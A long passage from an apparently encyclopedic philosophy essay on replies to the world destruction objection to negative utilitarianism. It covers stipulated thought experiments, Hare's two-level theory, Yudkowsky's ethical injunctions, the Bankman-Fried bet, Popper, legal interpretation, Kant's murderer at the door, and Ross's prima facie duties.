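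His answer to the practical question is no, because real lives affect other lives and there is no button. He also thinks people misunderstand consequentialism when they picture it as a search for a perfect final state. The goal is the best expected results over all time, so the last step towards a perfect world has no special value. He gives the example of factory farms. It may be reasonable to think the whole world should close them, but a small minority that tried to close them violently would most likely fail and give its cause a bad name.

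Ajantaival suggests that a desire to finish the job may distort people's judgement here. He cites a study in which people preferred helping 225 out of 300 people to helping 230 out of 920, although most agreed on reflection that it was better to help the larger number. Ending all suffering on Earth has a similar appeal because it would completely solve a familiar problem, but preventing a small fraction of the suffering that might occur beyond Earth could reduce suffering by far more.

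### Stipulating certainty

A critic can accept all of these arguments and change the case so that none of them applies. In the new case, the ruler's weapon is certain to work, so p is 1. The killing is painless, and nobody knows about it in advance. Life will never evolve again, there is nobody elsewhere to help, and anything else the ruler does will leave some suffering. The theory then implies, once again, that the ruler should kill everyone.

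The defender also cannot call the film robot a bad calculator if its estimates are correct within the story.

The case that gives Pearce's essay its title is even harder for the defender to answer. He asks whether it would be better that life had never arisen if the only unpleasant experience in its whole history were going to be a pinprick. A negative utilitarian could say that a pinprick is too trivial to count as suffering, but Pearce thinks this looks ad hoc, because she would then have to say where real suffering begins. She could also complain that the example trivialises her view, since the actual world contains torture and despair. Pearce has some sympathy with this complaint but admits that it does not restore the theory's coherence. He adds that she risks trivialising her view herself if she agrees that even a pinprick is too much.

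He then uses a version of the case against classical utilitarians. In this version, a godlike being adds up the pleasures and pains of every sentient creature and finds that they balance exactly. One more pinprick brings the total below zero, so the classical theory implies that the being ought to destroy the world. Practical considerations don't block this conclusion either.

### Whether stipulated cases count as evidence

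The online textbook chapter *Objections to Utilitarianism and Responses* describes four ways to answer a counterexample. A defender can show that a sophisticated application of the theory avoids the unwelcome result, show that the objection is illusory, point out that it applies to rival theories as well, or accept the result. The practical reply is an attempt at the first. It no longer works once the critic has fixed all the facts, and defenders then usually argue that nobody should trust their intuitions about such a strange case.

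Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, explains why intuitions might be unreliable there. He holds that they come from upbringing and past decisions, and that they need to be fairly simple and general so that people can learn them and use them in many situations. He compares this to learning to drive. The comparison also suggests how intuitions could go wrong. A driver who has only driven on dry roads may feel a strong urge to brake hard when she first hits ice, but the strength of that urge is no evidence that braking hard is right on ice. Hare argues that when someone questions whether an intuition fits a new situation, appealing to the intuition again is circular.

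H. J. McCloskey had attacked utilitarianism with examples of punishments that most people find unacceptable but that a utilitarian supposedly has to approve. In *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey*, Sprigge (1965) argues that these examples are often fanciful and so lose much of their force. He adds that if utilitarian principles never clashed with what comes naturally to ordinary people, they could not be used to criticise existing moralities. That is true, but a clash does not show whether the principles or people's natural responses are mistaken.

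John Quiggin (2003) writes in *Philosophical fictions* that examples against consequentialism typically ask readers to imagine that an action has good consequences when they know that in reality it has bad ones. A reader who condemns the ruler may therefore be reacting to what mass killing is really like rather than to the case as the critic describes it. Ajantaival similarly doubts that adding words like "instant" or "all else being equal" much changes people's feelings about death. He suggests that a reader may also be responding to her own distress at the thought of the button, though that distress is not supposed to be part of the case.

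These explanations work better for some stipulated cases than for others. Most people think it is wrong to drive through a red light at full speed, but most would object much less, or not at all, if they learned that the road was closed and empty and that the driver knew this. People can adjust their intuitions to the facts of the case when risk was the only thing wrong with the act. Chappell (2012) makes a similar point in *Counterexamples to consequentialism* about acts that usually lead to disaster. He argues that people are rarely justified in believing that such an act is safe this time, but that it can be morally acceptable if its safety really is guaranteed.

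In the ruler's case, by contrast, even if the killing is certain to succeed and painless, everyone still dies, and most of them wanted to live. If that is why people object, they have understood the stipulations, which don't remove their reason for objecting. The defender then has to argue that death without suffering is not bad, which is part of the theory in dispute.

Chappell also discusses acts that usually do harm but would have overwhelmingly good results in a particular case. He says that such an act may be acceptable, but that a committed consequentialist would probably have something better to do, and that an agent who would rather cause harm than save lives by gentler means may have a flawed character. This could explain why people would fear someone eager to press the button. It doesn't explain what would be wrong with a ruler who looked hard for an alternative and found none.

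One can also answer the objection by denying that a moral theory has to cover such cases. In a reply on AskPhilosophers, Pogge (2007) wrote that whether ethics should use bizarre thought experiments depends on what one takes morality to be. Some philosophers take it to be a timeless system of norms and values for all agents. If they are right, it has to give acceptable answers even for rulers with perfect weapons. If morality is instead a set of norms for human beings in something like their present circumstances, it may not have to, just as a highway code is no worse for giving bad advice about driving on the Moon.

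The same distinction affects what a stipulated case can refute. Stoner and Swartwood call wholly invented, heavily stipulated cases "fanciful examples" and note that philosophers typically use the famous ones as counterexamples to specific beliefs. Someone who believes only that governments should give priority to relieving suffering can dismiss the case of Smart's ruler, but a strict negative utilitarian cannot, because her criterion covers every possible act. She could add an exception for such cases, but she would need to explain why suffering stops being the only thing that matters when a ruler becomes powerful enough, and the obvious explanation is that it never was the only thing that mattered.

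Hare cannot dismiss the case as hypothetical either. He thinks anyone who makes a moral judgement must be willing to make the same judgement about every exactly similar situation, including hypothetical ones in which she is in the position of each of the other people involved. The ruler would have to ask whether he could accept the killing if he were one of the people about to die. Hare thinks this reasoning leads to the same judgements as utilitarianism, because the only acceptable judgement is the one that does best overall for everyone involved. But he does not say that only their suffering counts. A negative utilitarian who uses his reasons for distrusting intuitions still needs her own argument for ignoring the happiness and wishes of the people who would die.

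So a defender who relies on the practical reply has to concede, as the FAQ does for its preference-based version, that her opposition to killing everyone depends on the facts. She also has to say that a real attempt would be wrong because it would probably fail, make enemies and leave more suffering behind. On this odd account, the victims' wish to go on living matters only through its effects on suffering. Most people would say that killing the victims would be wrong even if the plan worked.

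The critic also has to give up the claim that an ordinary negative utilitarian has a duty to start plotting. If she is a classical utilitarian who says that in practice doctors should not kill patients for their organs, she has to allow negative utilitarians the same kind of answer. One intuition about the ruler does not automatically settle the matter either. The same textbook's *Introduction* says that one has to weigh the force of an intuition about a case against the plausibility of the principle, and that an intuition counts for less if it rests on a hidden mistake. The critic therefore needs to show that she would still make the same judgement while keeping the stipulated facts in mind, and the stranger those facts are, the harder it is for her to be sure that she has done so.

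## The reply that a moral theory is a standard, not a procedure to follow

The practical reply concerns what would probably happen if somebody tried to kill everyone. A consequentialist can also object to how the robot makes decisions. It works out every act from "minimise suffering", treating a criterion of rightness as a decision procedure. People who try to apply the criterion afresh in every situation may do fewer right acts than people who don't, and if so, the criterion gives them a reason to stop.

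### Why calculating can be wrong by a consequentialist's own standard

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick held that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, but denied that people should always aim for this. If the world is happier when parents act out of love for their children, utilitarians should want parents to act out of love.

Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, defended act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the available act with the best results. Critics had complained that anyone who tried to apply this view would run into practical difficulties or paradoxes. Bales answered that they had not separated an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for making decisions.

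In *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), a Polish version of the article, Bales describes the critics' argument that a person who calmly weighs the benefits of helping a drowning man against those of not helping has in effect decided not to help. Another difficulty is a regress. Suppose that an act utilitarian can do A or B, and stops to calculate which is better. Calculating is itself a third option, C. She now has to consider whether C is better than just doing A or B, but considering this is a fourth option, and so on for ever. Utilitarians usually reply that people can rely on rules of thumb, such as "help people in distress". The critics answer that an act utilitarian still has to decide, each time, whether to rely on the rule.

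The regress arises only if act utilitarianism requires people to calculate before they act, and it doesn't. An act can have the best results even if the agent did it without thinking. If a passer-by jumps in at once and saves a drowning man, she has acted rightly. Stopping to calculate would have been wrong, because he would have drowned. She can also act rightly out of habit without having worked out beforehand that the habit is a good one.

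A drawback of this defence is that it may be impossible to tell at the time which act is right, because Bales is defending a view that judges acts by their actual results rather than the results people foresee. Someone deciding what to do therefore needs another guide, and a consequentialist will judge that guide by the results of using it.

A guide can be worth following even though it sometimes leads to the wrong act. Suppose a woman has 100 opportunities to break a promise for the greater good. In 5 of them, breaking the promise would do 10 units of good on balance, and in the other 95 it would do 10 units of harm. If she keeps every promise, she acts wrongly 5 times. If she instead judges each case on its merits and is right 90% of the time, on average she will correctly break 4.5 promises, which gains 45 units, and mistakenly break 9.5, which loses 95. About two-thirds of the promises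 she breaks are ones she should have kept, and the overall result is 50 units worse than if she had kept them all.

More generally, let q be the share of cases that are real exceptions and a her accuracy. If the stakes are equal, judging case by case does better than following the rule only when a × q is greater than (1 − a) × (1 − q), which simplifies to a > 1 − q. In the example, she would have to be right more than 95% of the time. If real exceptions to a rule against murder occurred once in a million cases, she would have to be right more than 999,999 times in a million.

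Derek Parfit took this idea further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called a theory self-effacing if, by its own standards, people ought to make themselves believe some other theory. If believing in consequentialism made everyone cold and untrustworthy, consequentialists would have to hope that the belief died out. Parfit argued that this would not show the theory to be false. Similarly, a patient may recover better if she overestimates her chances of recovery, but that doesn't make her estimate accurate. People who think moral theories describe moral facts can readily accept this, but those who think the whole purpose of a moral theory is to guide people will question the point of a theory that nobody should believe.

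### Hare's archangel and prole

R. M. Hare worked out the fullest version of this reply in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they have learned, such as "keep your promises", and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they take full account of the facts and everyone's preferences to work out which act or principle would be best. In *Act utilitarianism* (2014), Eggleston classifies such views as indirect utilitarianism.

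To explain why people need both levels, Hare imagined two extreme characters. The archangel has superhuman knowledge, thinks at superhuman speed and has no bias towards himself. He has no use for intuitive principles, because he can see at once which act is best. The prole, whose name comes from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, cannot think critically at all and has to rely on principles he got from other people. Everyone is a bit of both, in proportions that vary between people and from day to day.

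On this account, a woman who computed each of her acts from "minimise suffering" would be mistaking herself for an archangel. Hare wanted people to do their critical thinking mainly when they have time to do it well, and to use it to choose principles and settle conflicts between them. He distrusted critical thinking by someone who is under pressure or stands to gain from the answer.

### Rule consequentialism

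People sometimes confuse this view with rule consequentialism, which also gives rules an important place. But rule consequentialism changes the criterion of right action.

Bales illustrates the motive for the change with an example from the philosopher Richard Brandt. A Frenchman living in wartime England must decide whether to obey the government's request to keep his room no warmer than 50°F. He reasons that nearly everyone else will comply, so his extra gas will not harm the war effort, and he will be much more comfortable at 70°F. Brandt thought this reasoning fitted act utilitarianism perfectly, which he saw as a serious fault in the theory. A rule utilitarian would judge the Frenchman's act by the heating rule that it would be best for people to have.

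Suppose the Frenchman is right about the effects. An indirect utilitarian like Hare has to say that turning up the heating was the right act, though a person with good habits would not have done it. A rule consequentialist says it was wrong. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Brad Hooker gives a careful version of the rule-consequentialist criterion. Roughly, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone in each new generation accepted it.

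This offers some protection even in stipulated cases, since a critic who stipulates the facts about one ruler and one weapon does not change which code would be best for everybody. But the protection depends on what makes results good. If only suffering counts, the best code is the one that would lead to the least suffering, and few codes would lead to less than one that forbade people to have children. A negative utilitarian who moves from acts to rules may therefore still have to accept the end of the world, though it would come gradually.

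Another old complaint, pressed by J. J. C. Smart, is that it is irrational to follow a rule for the sake of its good results when you know that breaking it would have better ones. Hooker's code partly answers this complaint by including a rule that requires people to prevent disasters. But a negative utilitarian can then ask why centuries of extreme suffering would not be a disaster.

### Rules that hold against one's own reasoning

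Hare's reasons for distrusting calculation are mostly general ones, such as lack of time and information. In two essays from 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky adds a more specific reason: people are biased towards certain conclusions. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) suggests that people evolved to believe sincerely that they would rule better than those in power, and then to help themselves once they got there, because ancestors who behaved this way left more descendants. If so, the fact that seizing power seems altruistic to someone is poor evidence that it is. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware", and proposes the seemingly contradictory rule that, for the good of the tribe, one should not cheat to seize power even when doing so would benefit the tribe.

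He explains the odd wording by saying that if the rule covered only cases where seizing power *seems* beneficial, would-be rulers would answer that in their case it really is beneficial.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ethical Injunctions*, applies the idea to murder, proposing that people should never murder an innocent person who has helped them, even if it is the right thing to do, because it is far more likely that they have made a mistake than that the murder is right. He grants that there may be exceptions, but compares them to winning lottery tickets. Some ticket will win, but this doesn't justify buying one, because nobody can tell in advance which it will be. His second reason for such rules is that history may show that some kinds of act occasionally go catastrophically wrong for reasons the people involved had left out of their calculations, and a more careful calculation from the same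 premises would leave them out again.

Yudkowsky questions whether people can solve this problem by including the bias and the unknown dangers in the calculation, then breaking the rule if that still looks best. He asks why anyone should suppose that this second round of reasoning is free from corruption. The promise example supports him, because the woman who is right 90% of the time would use the same judgement to decide how much to correct for her errors. A person who wants to break the promise will tend to find that a small correction is enough. He adds that the moment of temptation is a bad time to work out whether you are wiser than your ethics.

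Yudkowsky offers little evidence. He cites historical experience and says that the people who have tried to talk him into lying for a good cause always want their ethics to be laxer, but he does not count cases. Most people who have concluded that they ought to commit an atrocity were very plausibly wrong, but that supports a strong presumption more clearly than a rule without exceptions.

Yudkowsky discusses a hard case. During the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and three other saboteurs boarded a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for the German atomic programme. The watchman discovered them, but let them stay when Haukelid said they were escaping the Gestapo. Haukelid considered warning him, decided this might endanger the mission, and shook his hand. The ferry sank, and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely would not have got the bomb anyway, but he still cannot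 bring himself to condemn the decision. He ends by doubting whether he can endorse injunctions that hold in every state of knowledge a human being could be in.

However, the advice is about as clear as it can be for an ordinary person who has reasoned her way to killing everyone. The act is irreversible, nobody has experience of it, and it would require her to override billions of other people based on her own argument. She should conclude that her argument contains an error, even if she can't find it.

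### A bet on the whole world

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), Cowen describes a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth comes into being elsewhere and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asks Bankman-Fried whether he would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

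Bankman-Fried first checks that the two Earths would not interact, because people from the first might otherwise have settled the second anyway. He also asks how anybody could know that the offer was genuine. With those caveats, he is willing to play. When Cowen objects that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replies that it might instead end in "an enormously valuable existence".

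Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02.

| Rounds played | Value if every round is won | Chance that anything remains | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.00014% | 1.49 |

After ten rounds, expected value is up by 22%, and there is about 1 chance in 840 that anyone is around to benefit.

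In the pure hypothetical, the arithmetic is correct. If the right act is the one with the highest expected value, it is right to play every round, and a wiser way of making decisions would not change that. The result therefore can't be blamed on using the criterion as a decision procedure. A consequentialist who finds it intolerable has to revise the criterion, perhaps by giving extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes. A strict negative utilitarian would decline to play if the second Earth contained as much suffering as the first, because each round would then raise expected suffering by 2%.

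The distinction between criterion and procedure starts to matter when the 51% is an estimate. The bet breaks even at 50%, so if the true figure is 49%, the player loses 2% of expected value in each round and about 18% over ten. Nobody can estimate the odds of an unprecedented event to within two percentage points, and people who stand to gain from a bet are likely to overestimate its odds. A policy of refusing all such bets would forgo a small expected gain in the rare cases where the estimate was right.

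Elsewhere in the interview, Bankman-Fried describes following a policy of this kind. For six months he had tried to eat less meat by deciding afresh each day, but he would think about the vegetarian options for four minutes and then get a steak and cheese sandwich. He succeeded only when he gave up meat altogether. He had no objection in principle to meat from animals that had lived happily, but he did not want to work out at dinner whether a particular animal had. He had learned from experience that following a rule can work better than calculating each time.

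FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen 2024) quotes Judge Kaplan's remark in March 2024 that Bankman-Fried was willing to "flip a coin" over the continued existence of life on Earth. The judge also said that Bankman-Fried knew his trading firm was spending customers' money on risky investments, political contributions and property in the Bahamas. It is hard to know how much his moral theory had to do with this, since many people who were not utilitarians have also misused their customers' money.

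Two months before FTX collapsed, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised a related worry in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022). Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. Karnofsky warned that someone who maximises one thing will sacrifice everything else to it, which is disastrous if she is even slightly wrong about what matters. He thought the movement's members mostly avoided this danger through moderation and ordinary decency. After the collapse, he wrote that he would now be less reassuring about that.

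### When the stakes are highest

Knutsson gives three reasons why indirect utilitarianism doesn't answer the world destruction argument. One is that good habits don't change the criterion, and so don't change its verdict on R. N. Smart's ruler. Defenders have to accept this, but they can explain the critic's intuition. People who feel horror at mass killing are safer to have around than people who don't, so a utilitarian should be glad that the ruler's act horrifies people, and need not treat their horror as evidence that the act is wrong. This explanation will satisfy someone who already has good reasons to accept the criterion, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to accept it.

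Knutsson's next objection is that the best habits of mind vary between people. Even if it is best for almost everyone to be incapable of contemplating mass murder, it may be best for some president, dictator or corporate leader to be prepared to kill everyone if enough well-being depends on it. The promise example partly supports him. With the same accuracy and the same share of exceptions, judging case by case would have better results than following the rule once a correct exception did a little over twice as much good as a mistaken one did harm. For a rule with one real exception in a million cases, the ratio would have to be about 110,000 to one. Someone who thinks she can prevent all future suffering will believe that her case meets even that ratio. But she may overlook how much harm a mistake would do. If she is wrong about what humanity would have gone on to do, she may have caused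 more suffering than any tyrant in history.

His last objection applies to indirect utilitarians who think that some people should sometimes calculate. If they allow any calculation, he argues, the choice of whether to kill everyone is a strong candidate, because so much is at stake. Nobody would want a government to decide about nuclear weapons by rule of thumb. But large stakes also make errors more harmful. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Humans are utility monsters* observes that people should worry about conclusions that would make them especially effective, because if they have miscalculated, they will be especially effective at doing harm. One can accept both points by calculating with great care and refusing to act on the answer alone. A finance minister does something similar when she has other people check her figures before she spends the money. But this policy, too, would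 lead to the wrong act by the criterion if the ruler was right and the people checking her figures refused to agree.

*How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?* (richard_ngo, 2019) started a forum discussion in which Carl Shulman argued that utilitarians should want to bind themselves in advance. Shulman is not a utilitarian, but he has more sympathy for consequentialism than most people. He thought that if utilitarians made themselves unable to betray everyone else, other people could safely cooperate with them, and the gains from cooperation would be larger than the gains from conflict. Knutsson replied with the case of a totalitarian leader who is powerful enough to ignore what anyone else wants and has never committed himself to anything. Knutsson asked whether it would be best for this leader to bind himself when he finds that he can kill and replace everybody.

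Shulman gave some exotic reasons why even this leader should hesitate, for instance that the leader might be living in a simulation built to see how he behaves. Shulman granted that a critic could stipulate these reasons away, leaving a leader who would commit atrocities. He took this as a reason for everyone else to keep such people out of power while they still can. He suggested that sincere utilitarians could help by not seeking unaccountable power and by making their conduct easy for others to check. This is excellent practical advice, but it relies on other people to prevent the atrocities.

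### Whether anyone can live on two levels

Bernard Williams, who wrote the case against utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, doubted that people could separate their moral theory from their motives so neatly. In his best-known example, a man can rescue only one of several people in danger, and one of them is his wife. She might hope that his only motive for saving her would be that she is his wife. If he is also motivated by the thought that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, he has had, in Williams's phrase, "one thought too many".

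*The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, gives two possible answers. A utilitarian can say that caring about the general good already includes caring directly about each person, so concern for his wife is part of his utilitarian motive. Or he can adopt motives that are not utilitarian at all. Peter Railton (1984) defended the second answer in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*. He argued that consequentialism need not be self-defeating even if thinking about morality all the time would alienate people from those they love. His "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to living a life with good results, but does not especially care about thinking like a consequentialist. In Railton's example, Juan spends money on an extra visit to his wife that he could have given to charity. He goes because he loves her, but he would change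 the way he lives if he came to think it was morally indefensible.

Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, reject this answer. They argue that friendship is distinguished from other relationships partly by the conditions under which a person would give it up, and that Railton's agent has the wrong conditions whatever his motives are. For example, a close friend might enjoy your company for its own sake but be disposed to drop you as soon as somebody else could make slightly better use of her evenings. Railton can reply that the best disposition is much more loyal than that, and that every friendship has limits, since most people would stop seeing a friend who turned out to be a murderer. This seems right, but it means that his agent will sometimes stand by a friend when, by his own criterion, he should not.

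Williams also made a more political charge. Sidgwick had allowed that an act might be right if done in secret and wrong if done openly, and that it might even be best to keep this opinion fairly quiet. Williams called such views "Government House utilitarianism", because they reminded him of colonial officials who thought one morality suitable for themselves and a simpler one for the people they ruled. Hare's version is less objectionable, since each person is supposed to do both kinds of thinking. But Williams argued that each person's mind is then divided, because she has to feel that lying is wrong in itself while she is dealing with people, and regard that feeling as a useful device when she reflects.

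People do manage something like this. A surgeon may be disgusted by the thought of operating with unwashed hands, although she knows that washing matters only because of germs. Knowing this doesn't weaken her disgust, which keeps her patients safe when she is tired. So Williams was probably too pessimistic about the psychology. But if the surgeon knew for certain that her hands were already sterile, she would see no real objection to leaving them unwashed. A consequentialist who sees her own horror of killing the same way would, in the ruler's position, have to treat it as a feeling that no longer served its purpose.

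### A reasoner without human limits

Hare's archangel is always in that position. He is never tired, tempted or misinformed, so his accuracy is 100%, and judging case by case can never do worse for him than following a rule. The arguments from corrupted hardware do not apply to him either. Yudkowsky accepts this. He imagines a philosopher who stipulates that pushing one innocent person in front of a train is certain to save five. He suggests replying that the killing would be right for an uncorrupted mind, but that he won't extend that verdict to himself, because a human being with corrupted hardware can never have the knowledge the philosopher stipulates. Yudkowsky regards even this answer as something of a dodge, because people sometimes have to make such choices.

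He also describes minds with the opposite bias, which exaggerate the harm their self-interested acts do to others. They would need the rule that the ends do not *prohibit* the means, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. So he thinks the right rule depends entirely on how the reasoner tends to go wrong. He endorses "The end does not justify the means" for humans, but would not endorse it for a society of artificial minds that made well-calibrated estimates.

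Some rules would still bind a perfect reasoner, because their value depends on other people's expectations. LessWrong's *Ethical injunction* gives the example of a priest who hears confessions. Someone planning a murder will confess only if he expects the priest to keep quiet. If the priest makes an exception for murderers in order to save lives, they will stop confessing once they know about it, and he will have nothing to report. This is true however intelligent the priest is, so even an archangel who wanted people to confide in him would have to keep their secrets.

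But this gives him a reason for restraint only while he has something to gain from people's trust. If the weapon is secret and using it would kill everyone, he would lose nobody's trust by using it. Whether he uses it then depends on what his criterion counts. Hare's archangel gives weight to everyone's preferences, including their strong preference for staying alive, so he might well spare them. An archangel who counted only suffering would kill them all, without making any mistake about himself or the facts.

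## The reply that moral injunctions carry unstated limits

Hardly anyone who says "minimise suffering" is like that archangel. A nurse who says it probably also believes in keeping promises and leaving people alone, and would be appalled to be told she had recommended a massacre. Some defenders therefore reply that the short command was never the whole rule. Similarly, nobody thinks a fire marshal's order to "get everyone out of the building" is defective because it leaves out the word "alive".

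### What Popper wrote

Karl Popper's version of the command suits this reply best, because he listed it alongside other principles. In a note to the fifth chapter of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he gives what seem to him the most important principles of humanitarian and egalitarian ethics. The first is to tolerate everyone who is not intolerant, which includes respecting others' moral decisions. The second is to recognise that all moral urgency comes from suffering, and so to replace "Maximize happiness" with "The least amount of avoidable suffering for all", or "Minimize suffering" for short. The third is to fight tyranny, which Popper explains as protecting the other principles through laws and institutions instead of relying on the benevolence of people in power. He thinks the formula about suffering could become a fundamental principle of public policy, though "admittedly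 not the only one".

The longer formula is only slightly harder to abuse than the short one. "Avoidable" does not rule out the act of R. N. Smart's ruler, since his weapon makes almost all future suffering avoidable. "For all" may suggest that someone must survive to benefit, but the ruler could say that he had spared everyone equally. The neighbouring principles are a much bigger obstacle, because the ruler overrides the decisions of billions of people who want to go on living, on the strength of his own benevolence. Popper disliked "Maximize happiness" because he thought it was apt to produce a benevolent dictatorship, so he would hardly have accepted a benevolent dictator killing all his subjects.

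Popper's wider politics also count against the ruler. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wanted reformers to change one institution at a time, watch for unintended results and adjust, much as engineers improve a machine. His call to reduce suffering was about which problems they should tackle first. They could not adjust a policy that had killed everyone. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, a web page whose author sympathises with the strict theory, notes the irony that abolishing suffering throughout the living world would take the kind of vast plan that Popper feared.

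Commentators disagree about how widely Popper meant the principle to apply. *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* treats it as a rule of thumb for governments that does not apply to individual action. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* replies that Popper called the fight against suffering a duty and never limited that duty to governments. The remarks Ord quotes also come from a different note, which does not mention the three principles. The critique is probably right that "rule of thumb" is too weak. But it also holds that Popper opposed tyranny only as a way to protect his other two principles. If so, respect for other people's decisions has to be nearly the only limit that stops the ruler.

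Smart knew about the other principles and did not think they would help. He argued that tolerance and resistance to tyranny matter because intolerance and tyranny lead to misery in the long run, and that there is no long run if someone ends the world. Even if the principles matter independently of misery, he thought, anyone who took suffering seriously would give it priority over them. Neither argument is conclusive. A person can believe that tyranny causes misery and also that it would be wrong if it didn't. She can take suffering seriously without always giving it priority, just as a judge can take free speech seriously and still forbid reporters to name a juror. Smart's brother J. J. C. Smart later wrote that the principle of charity should stop people from reading Popper as a negative utilitarian at all, since a negative utilitarian who held two further principles would be very muddled.

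### How a rule can mean more than it says

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (V.10), Aristotle says that written laws need correcting because they have to be general, and on some subjects no general statement is right about every case. The lawmaker writes for the usual case, knowing that he will sometimes be wrong. In an unusual case, a fair judge corrects the law by asking what the lawmaker would have said if he had been there. Aristotle calls this equity, and compares it to the lead rulers that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

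Aristotle's lawmaker knows that there will be exceptions, but Ludwig Wittgenstein gives an example in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) of a limit that the speaker may never have considered. Somebody asks him to show the children a game, he teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person protests that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order. Clearly he need not have. So a critic can't prove that a limit is an afterthought by showing that nobody mentioned it or thought of it beforehand.

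In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued in the *Harvard Law Review* about how far a rule's wording determines its meaning. Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a park. He thought the rule plainly covers cars, but that some cases are doubtful, such as bicycles and roller skates. Fuller replied with the example of patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is as much a vehicle as any car, but no one can tell from the words alone whether the rule forbids the memorial.

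Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations, under which the police arrest two men. One is a passenger who nodded off sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. The other has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger has broken the law as worded. A judge who considers the law's purpose would probably let him go and be more concerned about the man with the pillow. Fuller concluded that people rely on a rule's purpose even in cases that look easy. Hart's side also has some force, because a rule would not be much use if it settled nothing until everyone had agreed on its purpose.

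Punishing the passenger would defeat the law's purpose, much as lethal injections would defeat the purpose of the instruction on the cancer ward. Teaching the children dice is more like disabling the smoke alarm to keep the house quiet. Gambling might entertain them very well, but something else the speaker cares about rules it out.

A painless end of the world would fully achieve the purpose of "minimise suffering", so any unstated limit that rules it out must, like the limit on dice, come from some other concern. Most people who use the phrase care about lives, wishes and rights for their own sake. A strict negative utilitarian cares about them only as means, and so cannot claim them as unstated limits on the command.

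### Kant and the murderer at the door

Literal reading can cause problems for other moral theories too. Immanuel Kant held that lying is wrong. The French writer Benjamin Constant objected to a German philosopher who thought it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether your friend is hiding in your house. Kant accepted that he had said something like this and defended it in a short 1797 essay, *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy*.

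Kant argued that someone who cannot avoid answering owes everyone the truth, however much harm may follow, because lies undermine the trust on which contracts depend. He also held liars responsible for the results of their lies. Suppose you tell a murderer looking for your friend that he has gone out, not knowing that he has just escaped through a window. The murderer leaves, meets him in the street and kills him. Kant thought you could justly be held responsible for the death. If you had told the truth, neighbours might have caught the murderer while he searched the house.

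Most people find this about as hard to believe as a duty to blow up the world. Kant's defenders can't blame a hostile critic for reading "do not lie" too literally, since Kant did so himself, but they can go back to the theory behind the rule. In *The Right to Lie* (1986), Christine Korsgaard argues that the lie satisfies Kant's requirement that people act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. A murderer who hides his purpose assumes you don't know that he is a murderer, so he would believe the lie even if everyone lied to murderers. But she thinks Kant's requirement never to treat people merely as means is stricter and forbids the lie, and she suggests that people may need special principles for dealing with evil.

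A critic who allows Kantians to correct "do not lie" by appealing to a more basic principle should allow consequentialists to correct their slogans in the same way. Korsgaard can make this correction because Kant derived the rule against lying from such a principle. A strict negative utilitarian cannot do the same for "minimise suffering", because it is already their most basic principle.

### Writing the limits in

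A philosopher who thinks the limits are real can include them in the theory. W. D. Ross did this in *The Right and the Good* (1930), which lists duties to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, act justly, help others, improve oneself and avoid injuring anyone. He calls each a prima facie duty, meaning it settles what a person should do unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. Relieving suffering is part of the duty to help others, which Ross thought was generally less stringent than the duty not to injure them.

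On this view, someone can say "relieve suffering" and mean it without any hidden clause about massacres. A woman who breaks a lunch appointment to help at a road accident has found that something else mattered more than her promise, not that "keep your promises" contained an unstated exception. Smart's ruler does relieve suffering, but he also injures everyone, breaks all his promises and treats his subjects unjustly.

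But Ross does not guarantee that the duty not to injure will outweigh other duties. He gives no formula for weighing them and leaves that to judgement. If the future contains enough agony, someone following Ross could in principle conclude that preventing it matters most. She would still have to regard the killing as a terrible wrong done for an even stronger reason, whereas a strict negative utilitarian would think nothing counted against it.

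Someone who wants a firmer limit can appeal to rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick distinguished between treating the prevention of rights violations as a goal and treating rights as side constraints. A person who accepts a side constraint must not violate rights herself, even to prevent more violations by others. Suppose there are eight billion people and half a million murders a year, and the ruler expects these figures to hold. If he only wants to minimise murders, he should kill everyone if he expects humanity to last more than 16,000 years, because the murders he prevents will outnumber the ones he commits. A side constraint against murder would forbid him to do this.

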